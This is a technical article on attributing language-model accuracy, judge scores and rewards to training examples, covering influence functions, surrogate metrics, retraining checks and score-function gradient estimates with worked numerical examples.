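# Training-data attribution for non-differentiable metrics: accuracy, judge scores and rewards

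## What is being attributed, and why accuracy gives no useful gradient

Training-data attribution is the study of how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Developers use it to trace a bad output to its sources, find mislabelled examples and decide which data to train on. Many of the fast methods build on the influence function, which statisticians developed from the 1970s on to measure how sensitive an estimate is to single observations. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

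These methods use derivatives to estimate how a number computed from the model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. That suits the loss, the smooth penalty that training minimises, but not accuracy, the share of generated programs that pass their tests, or the mark a judge gives an essay, which are usually the numbers people want explained. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods for choosing fine-tuning data often use loss instead for this reason, although lowering the loss and raising the pass rate are different goals. *Concept Influence* (2026) excludes such metrics by formally requiring that the behaviour under study be differentiable.

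### The counterfactual and its three parts

The underlying counterfactual question is what the metric would be if these examples had not been in the training set. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits this question into a choice of training data, a learning algorithm that turns the data into a model, and a measurement function that turns the model into a single number. The choice of data is represented by a list of weights, one per example, where 1 keeps the example and 0 leaves it out. Other papers call the measurement function an "evaluation function" or a "model output function". Here, a metric is a measurement that people care about for its own sake, and a surrogate is a differentiable quantity that stands in for it.

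Leave-one-out retraining directly measures an example's effect on a metric by deleting the example, training the model again, and subtracting one model's score from the other's. It needs no gradient, so it works with any metric, but a training set of a million examples requires a million extra training runs.

It can also miss the influence of near-duplicates. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that if the data contain two near copies of an example, deleting either one probably changes nothing, even though the pair matters.

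### The influence function

The influence function replaces the deletion with a small change of weight. Write ℓ(z, θ) for the training loss of example z when the model has parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average of that loss over all n examples. Suppose training ends at θ̂, where R is lowest, so that its gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Now give z a little extra weight ε. The new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

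∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. With H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, that leaves H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, and hence

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

So much for how the parameters move. The chain rule then gives the effect on any measurement m:

dm/dε = −∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted effect of a deletion is −1/n times this quantity. A positive influence marks a helpful example if m is accuracy, but a harmful one if m is test loss. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) writes the formula without the minus sign.

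The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the example moves the parameters, H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists that move, and ∇m converts the resulting shift into a change in the measurement. Because the measurement appears only in ∇m, replacing loss with accuracy leaves the estimated parameter shift, and any error in it, unchanged.

The estimated parameter shift can be quite inaccurate, because the derivation assumes that R is strictly convex and twice differentiable and that training reached its minimum, none of which is guaranteed for neural networks. Koh and Liang added a damping term to the Hessian of a small convolutional network that had not converged, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in test loss. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that its estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks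 but often wrong for deeper ones. So if an attribution computed on loss fails to predict accuracy, the cause may be the estimated parameter shift rather than the surrogate.

### TracIn

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by tracking how training steps changed the test loss. If plain gradient descent uses one example z at step t, with learning rate η, the step moves the parameters by −η ∇ℓ(z, θₜ). To first order, this lowers the loss on a test example z′ by η ∇ℓ(z′, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ). TracIn sums this quantity over all the steps that used z, and a positive total means that z lowered the test loss. Replaying every step is rarely practical, so the usual version takes the same sum over a few saved checkpoints.

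TracIn uses a different counterfactual from leave-one-out. It divides the total change in test loss over training among the training examples, so near copies each get a share of the credit.

Garima and colleagues start from an idealised definition that credits each training example with the actual drop in test loss over the steps that used it. This definition uses no gradients, so accuracy could replace loss, and the credits would still add up to the total gain in accuracy. But it requires testing the model after every step, and it doesn't work when a step uses a batch of examples, because there is no obvious way to divide one change among them. The first-order approximation solves the batching problem, but it needs the gradient of the test metric, and accuracy has no useful gradient.

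Many attribution methods depend on the gradient of the measurement. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives a family of methods, including influence functions and simple gradient products, from the product of this gradient and an estimated difference in parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom compute the exact derivative through the entire training run, but this doesn't help with accuracy, because its exact derivative is zero.

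### One prediction with a threshold

A toy spam filter shows why accuracy gives no useful gradient. It has one parameter θ, its estimate of the chance that a message containing a certain word is spam. It learns from eight such messages, five of them spam, by minimising the squared error ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The best fit is the average label, θ = 5/8 = 0.625. The filter flags a message containing the word when θ is above 0.6. The one test message contains the word and is spam, so the filter correctly flags it and has an accuracy of 1.

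Accuracy stays at 1 if θ moves from 0.625 to 0.62 or 0.63, so its slope at 0.625 is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at 0.6, where accuracy jumps and the slope is undefined. The influence function multiplies by the slope at 0.625, so all eight training messages get a score of zero.

If we delete any one of the five spam messages and retrain, the average becomes 4/7, about 0.571, which is below the threshold, and accuracy drops from 1 to 0. Yet the formula assigns each of these messages an attribution of zero.

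The rest of the formula worked well. The Hessian here is 1 and the deleted message's loss gradient is 0.625 − 1 = −0.375, so the predicted shift in θ is −0.375/8. This puts θ at 0.578, against a true value of 0.571. When the measurement is squared error on the test message, the predicted rise is 0.018 and the true rise is 0.022.

One could also put the predicted 0.578 back into the filter and see that the message now gets through. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) suggests this kind of plug-in step for a different purpose, to reduce the error from approximating a curved test loss with a straight line. The step only evaluates the measurement, so it works even where the measurement jumps. But this example has only eight messages. The shift from one deletion shrinks roughly as 1/n, so in a large training set it will hardly ever move a prediction across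 its threshold, and nearly all the scores would be zero again. Deleting big groups would move more predictions, but it would also apply the linear estimate to much larger changes than it was designed for.

With a larger test set, accuracy changes in smaller steps, such as 0.001 for 1,000 items, but it is still flat between them. A large intervention crosses many steps, so the overall trend can look smooth. A surrogate such as the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the alternatives, measures how close each item is to switching between right and wrong. But a surrogate may rank training examples differently than accuracy would, and the next section gives a small numerical example in which loss and accuracy disagree.

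Small changes to training data can flip a model's predictions. Koh and Liang used a dog-versus-fish image classifier that got 591 of 600 test images right. For 335 of those 591, each attacked separately, they could make the retrained model misclassify the test image by imperceptibly changing just one of the 1,800 training images. They found these changes by following the gradient of the test loss. A surrogate such as test loss can therefore help locate training data that affect whether a prediction is correct, at least in a worst-case search. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary deletions, and it retrained only the top layer of the network.

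### Four obstacles

"Non-differentiable" covers several different problems, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

The problem with the spam filter is the step in its metric. Accuracy and exact match both have this step because a rule turns the model's smoothly varying internal scores into right or wrong.

Text generation adds another problem, because the model samples a discrete output before anyone scores it. For example, the expected pass rate of generated programs is a sum over all possible programs, where each term is the probability of writing that program times 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. Those probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, so the expected pass rate, unlike accuracy, generally has a useful gradient. However, the sum has far too many terms to compute, and ordinary backpropagation can't pass through a random draw. The standard solution is a score-function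 estimator, which weights the log-probability gradient of each sampled output by its score. If the model always writes its most likely token instead of sampling, the pass rate becomes a step function of the parameters, as accuracy is, and has no useful gradient.

Some scorers, such as human raters and judge models on someone else's server, provide no gradient. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, face the same problem in robotics, where the expected return of a control policy depends on the physics of the environment and on a reward function, both unknown to the method. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) lists reward models with language-model judges and BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, as metrics without a straightforward gradient. That is true in practice, but for different reasons. A reward model whose weights are available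 is an ordinary network that one can differentiate through, and the gradient is lost earlier, when the text it scores is sampled. For judge scores, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, recommend sampling several outputs, having the judge score each, and building the gradient from the scores.

A non-smooth training loss causes problems in the other part of the formula, H and ∇ℓ. Koh and Liang tested this with a support vector machine, a classifier whose hinge loss has a kink. Influence scores computed on the raw hinge badly overestimated the effect of deletions. When they smoothed the kink for the influence calculation only, and kept the trained weights, predicted and actual changes in the original hinge loss correlated at 0.95. This result does not prove that smoothing also works for accuracy, because accuracy has no slope anywhere, while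 a hinge has one on one side of its kink. Ilyas and Engstrom describe a broader form of the problem, in which a slight change to the data weights causes large, erratic changes in the outcome of training. They address it by training with a smoother version of the same routine.

*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) addresses a related problem that is easy to confuse with this one. Ranking and contrastive losses can be smooth, but they don't split into one term per example, so there is no single term for the weight ε to multiply.

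| Obstacle | Smooth surrogate | Score-function estimate | Estimate from metric values at perturbed parameters | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in the metric | Yes | Yes, if the model samples its answers | Yes, if the perturbations are large enough to cross thresholds | Yes |
| Discrete sampling of text | Only by measuring something else, such as loss on a reference answer | Yes | Yes, with sampling noise | Yes |
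| Closed scorer | Only by replacing the scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-smooth training loss | No; smooth the training loss instead | No | No | Yes |

### Checking an attribution against retrained models

Retraining avoids every obstacle in the table, so it is also used to test attribution methods. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), defined by Park and colleagues. They draw random subsets of the training set, all the same size, then train a model on each and record the measurement. They predict each measurement by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, averaged over test examples, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Park and colleagues put the number of trained models needed at 100 to 500.

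The definition of LDS doesn't require a differentiable measurement, so one can compute it for accuracy. But accuracy on a single test item is either 0 or 1, and most of the retrained models tie, so accuracy over a whole test set is a better choice. Most published values are for loss. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and compared four methods on loss. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for computing the exact derivative, scored 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates that derivative from a few checkpoints, scored 0.39. The influence-function methods EK-FAC and TrackStar, which rely on approximate Hessians, scored 0.26 and 0.18. The three methods that need less compute therefore had modest scores even on loss, which has a useful gradient.

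Two training runs on identical data give different models if the random seed differs. This variation, called retraining noise, limits how accurate even a perfect attribution method can be. Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction as the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome over seeds, plus the variance of the outcome around that average. No attribution method can reduce the variance term, since the data didn't cause it. Experimenters can average over many seeds to study the training procedure in general, or they can fix the seed and the order of the data, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, to remove the noise and study one particular model.

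The two answers can differ greatly. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic and scored blocks of 512 tokens by their effect on loss. Within short stretches of a single run, the scores predicted the results of retraining very well, with an LDS of up to 0.99. But rankings of the same blocks under different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Most configurations used one seed, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

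Noise makes effects on accuracy harder to detect. On a test set of 200 problems, one flipped answer changes accuracy by half a percentage point, but deleting one training example usually flips no answers. An experiment that targets accuracy therefore has to delete data in large groups or average over many runs, and often both.

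## Theory of smooth stand-ins for a discrete score

A surrogate replaces the steps of a metric with a smooth curve, so that the influence formula can use its slope. The choice of curve hardly matters for a single test item but matters a lot for a test set, because each curve gives some items more weight than others, and these may not be the items on which accuracy depends.

### The usual surrogates

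Take a test item with a known right answer, and let p be the probability that the model gives to that answer. The log-odds margin is f = log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns the margin back into the probability: p = σ(f). Four common surrogates are all functions of f:

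- the log-likelihood, log p = −log(1 + exp(−f)), whose negative is the usual loss
- the probability of the right answer, σ(f)
- the margin f itself
- a sigmoid with temperature t, σ(f/t), which approaches the 0-or-1 step of accuracy as t shrinks (at t = 1 it is just the probability)

All four rise whenever f rises. If s(f) is any one of them, its gradient is s′(f) ∇f by the chain rule, and s′(f) is a positive number that doesn't depend on the training example. Switching surrogates therefore multiplies every attribution for that item by the same positive constant, which leaves the ranking of training examples unchanged. A similar result holds for retraining after large deletions. If one retrained model has a higher margin on the item than another, it also has a higher probability, a lower loss, and equal or higher accuracy on that item.

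The margin has two versions. TRAK (Park and colleagues) uses the log-odds. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which fits regressions to the outcomes of retrained models, takes the logit of the correct class (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and subtracts the highest wrong logit. The two versions are equal when there are two classes but can differ in sign when there are more. If a model gives the right answer probability 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each, it answers correctly and the logit gap is 0.29, but the log-odds margin is −0.41. The threshold of a sigmoid on the log-odds is therefore slightly off. The logit gap has the right threshold but also has a kink wherever two wrong answers tie for the highest wrong logit, which is harmless in datamodels because they need no gradient.

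### How each surrogate weights the test items

People usually want to explain performance on a whole test set. *Concept Influence*, for instance, offers the loss summed over all test items as its example of a measurement. For any of the surrogates above, the sum is m = Σ s(fᵢ), where i runs over the test items, and its gradient is

∇m = Σ s′(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ.

Putting this into the influence formula gives

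influence of z on m = Σ s′(fᵢ) × (influence of z on fᵢ).

All surrogates sum the same effects on the margins, but with different weights, s′(fᵢ). The table gives the weights for items with margins of 0.1, −0.2, 3 and −4.

| Surrogate | Weight s′(f) | f = 0.1 | f = −0.2 | f = 3 | f = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 1 − p | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
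| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, t = 0.5 | σ(f/t)(1 − σ(f/t)) / t | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sigmoid, t = 0.1 | the same | 1.97 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Log-likelihood gives the most weight to items that the model gets badly wrong. In Koh and Liang's influence formula for logistic regression, this weight is a separate factor, σ(−f) for the test item. A matching factor for the training example gives more influence to training examples with a high loss. Changing the surrogate removes only the test item's factor.

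The margin weights all items equally, including those the model already answers with near certainty. A sharp sigmoid gives nearly all the weight to borderline items, the only ones a small change in the training data can flip.

### An example in which loss and accuracy disagree

Suppose these four items each have two possible answers, so that a positive margin means a correct response. The model gets the first and third right, so its accuracy is 50%. A developer is considering removing one of two batches of training data. Removing batch A would raise the second item's margin from −0.2 to 0.1, and removing batch B would raise the fourth item's margin from −4 to −2. Neither removal would change any other margin.

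Removing A raises accuracy to 75%, while removing B leaves it at 50% because the fourth item is still wrong. But mean loss falls by only about 0.04 for A and by 0.47 for B, so a developer who ranked the batches by loss would remove B. Ranking them by total margin would lead to the same mistake, since it rises by 0.3 for A and by 2 for B.

Even the probability of the right answer ranks A and B in the wrong order. Removing A raises it by 0.075 on the affected item, and removing B raises it by 0.101. At t = 0.5 the gains are 0.149 for A and 0.018 for B, which matches the order under accuracy. The order switches at about t = 0.89.

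Something like this may happen in practice. *LESS* (2024), which picks fine-tuning data by comparing gradients, checks validation loss against accuracy at successive checkpoints for several model sizes and tasks. Lower loss did not always come with higher accuracy. This check compares stages of training rather than deletions, and the weighting of items is only one possible cause. *LESS* notes that any other objective could replace loss in its derivation, but leaves that to future work.

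### The price of a small temperature

A small t brings the surrogate closer to accuracy, but it can make influence estimates worse. An influence function estimates the change in the surrogate by multiplying the slope at the current margin by the change in margin, and a sharp sigmoid has a steep slope only over a short stretch. Here are the actual and estimated changes for the example, assuming that the attribution method predicts the margin changes perfectly.

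| t | A, actual gain | A, linear estimate | B, actual gain | B, linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.612 | 0.315 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.863 | 0.106 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

As t falls, the actual gain for A approaches 1, which corresponds to one item changing from wrong to right. The linear estimate rises at first and then falls to zero, which brings back the original problem with accuracy. At t = 0.01, an item with a margin of −0.2 is already too far from the threshold to affect the estimate noticeably.

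In the row for t = 1, the actual change in probability is larger for B, but the linear estimate is larger for A. The probability curve is almost flat at −4, so the estimate misses most of the increase as the item moves to −2. An influence function on probability would therefore rank these batches as accuracy does, but only because it underestimates the change in probability for B. With other numbers, the same error could make its ranking disagree with accuracy.

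A small t also means that few items have much weight. An item whose margin is more than about 4t from zero gets less than a tenth of the peak weight. Suppose 1,000 test items have margins spread evenly between −5 and 5. About 800 of them are within 4t of zero at t = 1, about 80 at t = 0.1, and only 8 at t = 0.01. With only 8 items, errors in the predicted effects on their margins hardly average out in the total. If the errors are independent from item to item, cutting t to a quarter roughly doubles the noise in the total.

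With unlimited test items, accuracy would normally have a well-defined slope, equal to the density of items at the threshold times the average rate at which changing the training weights moves those items. A sigmoid estimates that slope from a finite test set, and t acts like the bin width of a histogram. It must be small enough to exclude items that can't flip but large enough to include enough items for the estimate. A reasonable starting value for t is about the size of the margin shifts the deletions are likely to cause. For single deletions from a large training set, those shifts are tiny, and a usable t will have to be much larger.

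### The smoothed-hinge experiment

The idea of smoothing a kink or a step for the influence calculation goes back at least to Koh and Liang and their support vector machine, which told handwritten 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's score for the correct label, and the kink is at s = 1. They replaced it with

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. They picked a misclassified test image at random and retrained without each of its 100 most influential training images in turn. The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes was for t = 0.001. It was still 0.91 at t = 0.1, and they report a similar trend for other test images.

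The raw hinge failed because its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian contained no information about how close a training example was to the kink. The smoothed hinge's second derivative is a bump around the kink, with the same formula as the weight of a sigmoid with temperature t.

Koh and Liang smoothed a training loss, not an accuracy metric, and their success with a very small t probably doesn't carry over to accuracy. Training a support vector machine typically leaves some examples exactly at the kink in the loss, where even a narrow bump covers them, but nothing similar places test items on the boundary between right and wrong.

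### Why datamodels and TRAK use margins

Ilyas and colleagues considered predicting correctness directly and gave several reasons against it. Correctness doesn't measure the model's confidence. They were fitting a linear model by least squares, which handles 0-or-1 outcomes badly. And for over 30% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the models they trained were either all right or all wrong, so those images had no variation to explain.

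To compare the remaining continuous outputs, they trained 200 models on one fixed subset of the data, so that only the randomness of training could make the models differ. For each test image, they then tested whether the 200 outputs looked normally distributed, as textbook least squares assumes. The test rejected normality for almost every image when the output was correctness, probability or loss. For the margin, the results were consistent with normal data. They call the test a heuristic, since passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the regression to work.

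Park and colleagues use the margin for a related reason. TRAK predicts the outcome of training on a subset by adding up scores, and no additive method can do well on an output that doesn't respond roughly linearly to the training data. Because the loss equals log(1 + exp(−f)), they can approximate a network's margin f as a linear function of its parameters and keep the curved part of the loss exact. Training then looks like logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of deleting one example. Linearising the loss itself would also replace the curved part with a linear approximation, which they say works poorly.

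These are good reasons to think that margins are easier to predict than loss or correctness. But they don't imply that the data that most improve the average margin also most improve accuracy, which is false in the example above. Both papers attribute one test item at a time, where a higher margin can only help. The problem arises when the results are added up over a test set.

### When a surrogate keeps the ranking on a test set

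The sum is safe when every test item has at least as high a margin after removing A as after removing B. Removing A then scores at least as well on accuracy and on any surrogate that increases with the margin. The same result holds if the two lists of margins are sorted from lowest to highest and each margin in A's list is at least as high as the one in the same position in B's.

In the example, the sorted margins are −4, 0.1, 0.1 and 3 after removing A, and −2, −0.2, 0.1 and 3 after removing B. Removing A gives a lower margin in the first position and a higher one in the second. Whenever the lists cross like this, some increasing surrogate will rank A above B and another will rank B above A, so the ranking depends on the choice of surrogate. Such crossings seem likely to be common with real data, where a batch of poetry and a batch of code will help with different questions. Surrogates should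 agree more often when the candidates differ mainly in quality, such as clean and corrupted copies of the same examples.

LDS can't detect a bad weighting of items, because it ranks the retrained models separately for each test item and then averages the correlations. For a single item, ranking the models by margin, probability or lowest loss gives the same order. This holds only approximately for Park and colleagues' results, because they average the outputs of five models per subset before ranking. A method can therefore have a high LDS on every item and still rank training data badly for accuracy over the whole test set. Testing for that requires summing the measurement over the test set before computing the correlation.

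### Exact match over many tokens

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token (the word piece a language model writes at each step) is correct. When the model samples its answer, the probability of an exact match is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Small changes in these probabilities therefore compound. For example, raising the probability of each of 20 tokens from 0.9 to 0.95 raises P from 0.12 to 0.36.

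The log-likelihood of the answer is the sum of the token log-likelihoods, so it rises steadily as the token probabilities increase, while P stays near zero and then rises sharply. Raising 20 tokens from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 1.9 to the log-likelihood, more than the 1.1 from the change above, yet P stays below one in 100,000. Across test items, loss therefore has the same bias as before. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the expected exact-match score weights each answer's log-likelihood gradient by P, while summed log-likelihood weights it by 1. Answers that the model has almost no chance of producing can dominate the loss gradient while contributing almost nothing to the exact-match gradient.

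Within one answer, however, the bias of log-likelihood towards bad items is useful, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Consider an answer of three tokens with margins 4, 4 and −0.5, where the model's most likely third token is wrong. Raising the first two margins to 6 adds 4 to the sum of margins but only 0.03 to the log-likelihood, and P goes from 0.36 to 0.38. Raising the third to 0.1 adds only 0.6 to the sum of margins but 0.33 to the log-likelihood. P rises to 0.51, and a model that always writes its most likely token now gets the answer right. Park and colleagues use a sum of token margins when they apply TRAK to a language model that fills in masked words. For exact match on long answers, that sum could give a lot of credit to data that only make easy tokens easier. If the model always writes its most likely token, the lowest logit gap among the tokens decides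 exact match, with each gap computed given the correct preceding text.

The arithmetic experiments of Lee and colleagues show that loss can respond to training data much earlier than exact match does. They measured the skill by exact match on 200 held-out two-step problems, but their attribution scores targeted loss on the answers. In short stretches of training before, during and after the smaller model acquired the skill, the LDS on loss ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, although exact match changed by only a handful of problems before its main rise. For the larger model, the LDS was at least 0.86 even in a stretch that began when the model solved none of the 200 problems. Exact match could hardly have separated helpful from harmful data at that point. However, the LDS here only tests predictions of loss, so these results don't show that the data that lowered loss early on also produced right answers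 later.

### Preference loss

Many tasks have no single right answer, so there is no p to compute. If a judge can say which of two responses is better, one can use a pairwise preference loss instead. The usual formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, let

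h = log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)],

where π is the model and π₀ is a frozen reference model. The loss is −log σ(βh), where β is a positive constant that controls how far training lets the model drift from the reference. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes it as effectively a classification loss over pairs. The quantity h takes the place of the margin, and the weight on its gradient is β σ(−βh). This is the log-likelihood weight again, so the pairs that the model has most clearly the wrong way round count most. If the reference is the very model under study, h is zero for every pair and they all count equally.

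A positive h means that the model favours the preferred response more than the reference does, but the model may still be more likely to write the rejected one.

*ProDS* (2025) uses the DPO loss to select fine-tuning data. GPT-4 scores two responses to each validation prompt, and the scores determine which response is preferred in each pair. The gradient of the loss on these pairs becomes the target for attribution. This allows a closed judge's scores to be used in a differentiable formula, but each pair records only which response won, so a narrow win counts the same as a wide one.

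*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses a preference loss to look for the training data behind a harmful behaviour. It adapts *LESS* to DPO and builds 150 validation pairs in which a harmful response is preferred over a harmless one. It then flags training examples whose gradients align with those of the pairs as possible causes. As with any surrogate built on fixed responses, the model may never write either response in a pair, and its preference between them may not track the score of the responses it does write.

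## Theory of estimates made by sampling the model's outputs

A surrogate built on fixed answers measures how the model treats text that it may never write. The alternative is to sample answers from the model, score them with the real metric, and estimate how the average score would change with the parameters. This doesn't require differentiating the scorer, so the scorer can be unit tests, a human rater or a closed judge model.

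### The log-derivative identity

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes output y in response to prompt x, and let r(y) be the score of that output. The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Only π depends on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y|x). Sampling can't estimate that sum directly, because it isn't an average over the model's outputs. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so we can write π ∇log π in place of ∇π:

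∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y|x)].

This is an average over outputs sampled from the model, so even a few samples give an unbiased estimate. For a language model, log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. The score is used only as a number, so it doesn't have to be differentiable.

The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the score-function estimator to several groups in the 1960s, one of which worked on nuclear reactor design. The estimator takes its name from ∇log π, which statisticians call the "score function". The name does not refer to the score r.

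The identity can fail if the parameters determine which outputs are possible. The survey's example is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. Its mean is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the identity gives −1/2. A language model gives every token some probability, so plain sampling avoids this problem. But many systems sample only from a shortlist of the few most likely tokens, and the shortlist changes abruptly as the parameters change. The identity then gives the slope between these changes and leaves out the jumps in the mean that they cause. The log-probabilities must also come from the distribution that produced the samples, including its temperature and any shortlist.

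### An average of ordinary influences

The measurement appears in the influence formula only through its gradient. Substituting the identity for that gradient gives

dJ/dε = E[r(y) × I(z, y)], where I(z, y) = −∇log π(y|x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

I(z, y) is the ordinary influence of training example z on the log-likelihood of output y, and it is positive if extra weight on z makes y more likely. The influence of z on the expected score is the average of I(z, y) over sampled outputs, weighted by the score of each y. So any tool that can attribute the log-likelihood of a given text can also attribute a pass rate. Wang and colleagues use this approach to choose fine-tuning data. Agia and colleagues prove the same result for robots, where the physics of the environment drops out of the formula because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

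In practice the calculation has five steps:

1. Sample several outputs for each test prompt, with the same decoding settings as the real evaluation.
2. Score each output with the metric.
3. Subtract a baseline from each score, such as the average score for that prompt.
4. Multiply the gradient of each output's log-probability by its adjusted score, and average over outputs and prompts. Call the result ĝ.
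5. For each training example z, compute −ĝᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The first four steps are done only once, regardless of the number of training examples, and the fifth takes the same amount of compute as it does for loss. TracIn doesn't need a Hessian, but it needs a new ĝ, and therefore new samples, at each checkpoint.

*GradAlign* (2026) estimates ĝ in much the same way to choose problems for reinforcement learning, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but it doesn't use the Hessian. The model would learn from its own scored answers to the candidate problems, so these problems have no fixed loss and their gradients must also be estimated from samples. *GradAlign* draws fewer samples for each candidate than for each validation problem, because precision matters less there. An error in one candidate's gradient affects only that candidate's attribution, whereas an error in ĝ affects the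 attributions of all the candidates.

Errors in ĝ cause similar errors in the attributions of two training examples with similar gradients, so the difference between their attributions is more reliable than either attribution alone.

If more test prompts are available, adding prompts is usually better than drawing more samples for each one. Two samples for each of 500 prompts generally estimate the average gradient better than ten for each of 100, because prompts also differ from one another.

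When exact match accepts only one answer, the gradient of the expected score is P ∇log P, where P is the model's probability of producing that answer. One forward and backward pass gives both factors without sampling. Sampling is needed when many different outputs can earn credit, as with programs, essays, or answers that follow written reasoning.

### One prompt with a pass rate of 20%

Suppose a model responds to a prompt with either a program that passes its tests or one that fails. The model has one parameter θ, and it writes the passing program with probability p = σ(θ) = 0.2. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the true gradient of the expected score is 0.16. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.8 for the passing program and −p = −0.2 for the failing one.

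A single sample gives the following estimates, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Estimate after a pass (20% of samples) | Estimate after a fail (80% of samples) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

All three estimates are correct on average, but without a baseline the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate is twice the size of the true gradient. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so reducing it to a tenth of the true gradient takes 400 samples without a baseline and 225 with a baseline of 0.2.

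Ten samples contain no pass about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The estimate without a baseline is then zero, and so is the attribution of every training example. With a fixed baseline of 0.2, the estimate would be 0.04. If the baseline is the average of the ten scores, both the baseline and the estimate are zero.

### Choosing a baseline

Subtracting a constant baseline b from each score does not change the average estimate. The change would be −b E[∇log π], which is zero because Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The baseline can differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the output whose score it adjusts.

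A baseline matters most when scores are far from zero. Suppose a judge gives the passing program a mark of 8 and the failing one a mark of 7. The true gradient is still 0.16, since the marks still differ by 1, but without a baseline the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate rises from 0.32 to 3.12. Subtracting the average mark of 7.2 lowers it to 0.24, so the same precision requires 169 times fewer samples. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts scores in a similar way when attributing a reinforcement-learning agent's return, because raw returns made the influence estimates too noisy.

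The average score is not always the best baseline. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organised patterns, derives the constant with the lowest variance:

b* = E[r ‖∇log π‖²] / E[‖∇log π‖²].

The value b* is an average of the scores in which outputs with longer gradients count for more. In the example it is 0.8, which removes the variance entirely, but only because the example has two outputs and one parameter. If gradient length is unrelated to the score, b* is the ordinary average score.

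*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* notes that subtracting the average can make the estimate worse. If the pass probability in the example is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the true gradient is again 0.16, but a baseline of 0.8 triples the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.24. Such an increase is probably uncommon in large models. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) constructs cases where the best baseline is arbitrarily better than the expected return, but finds that the two usually reduce variance about equally well.

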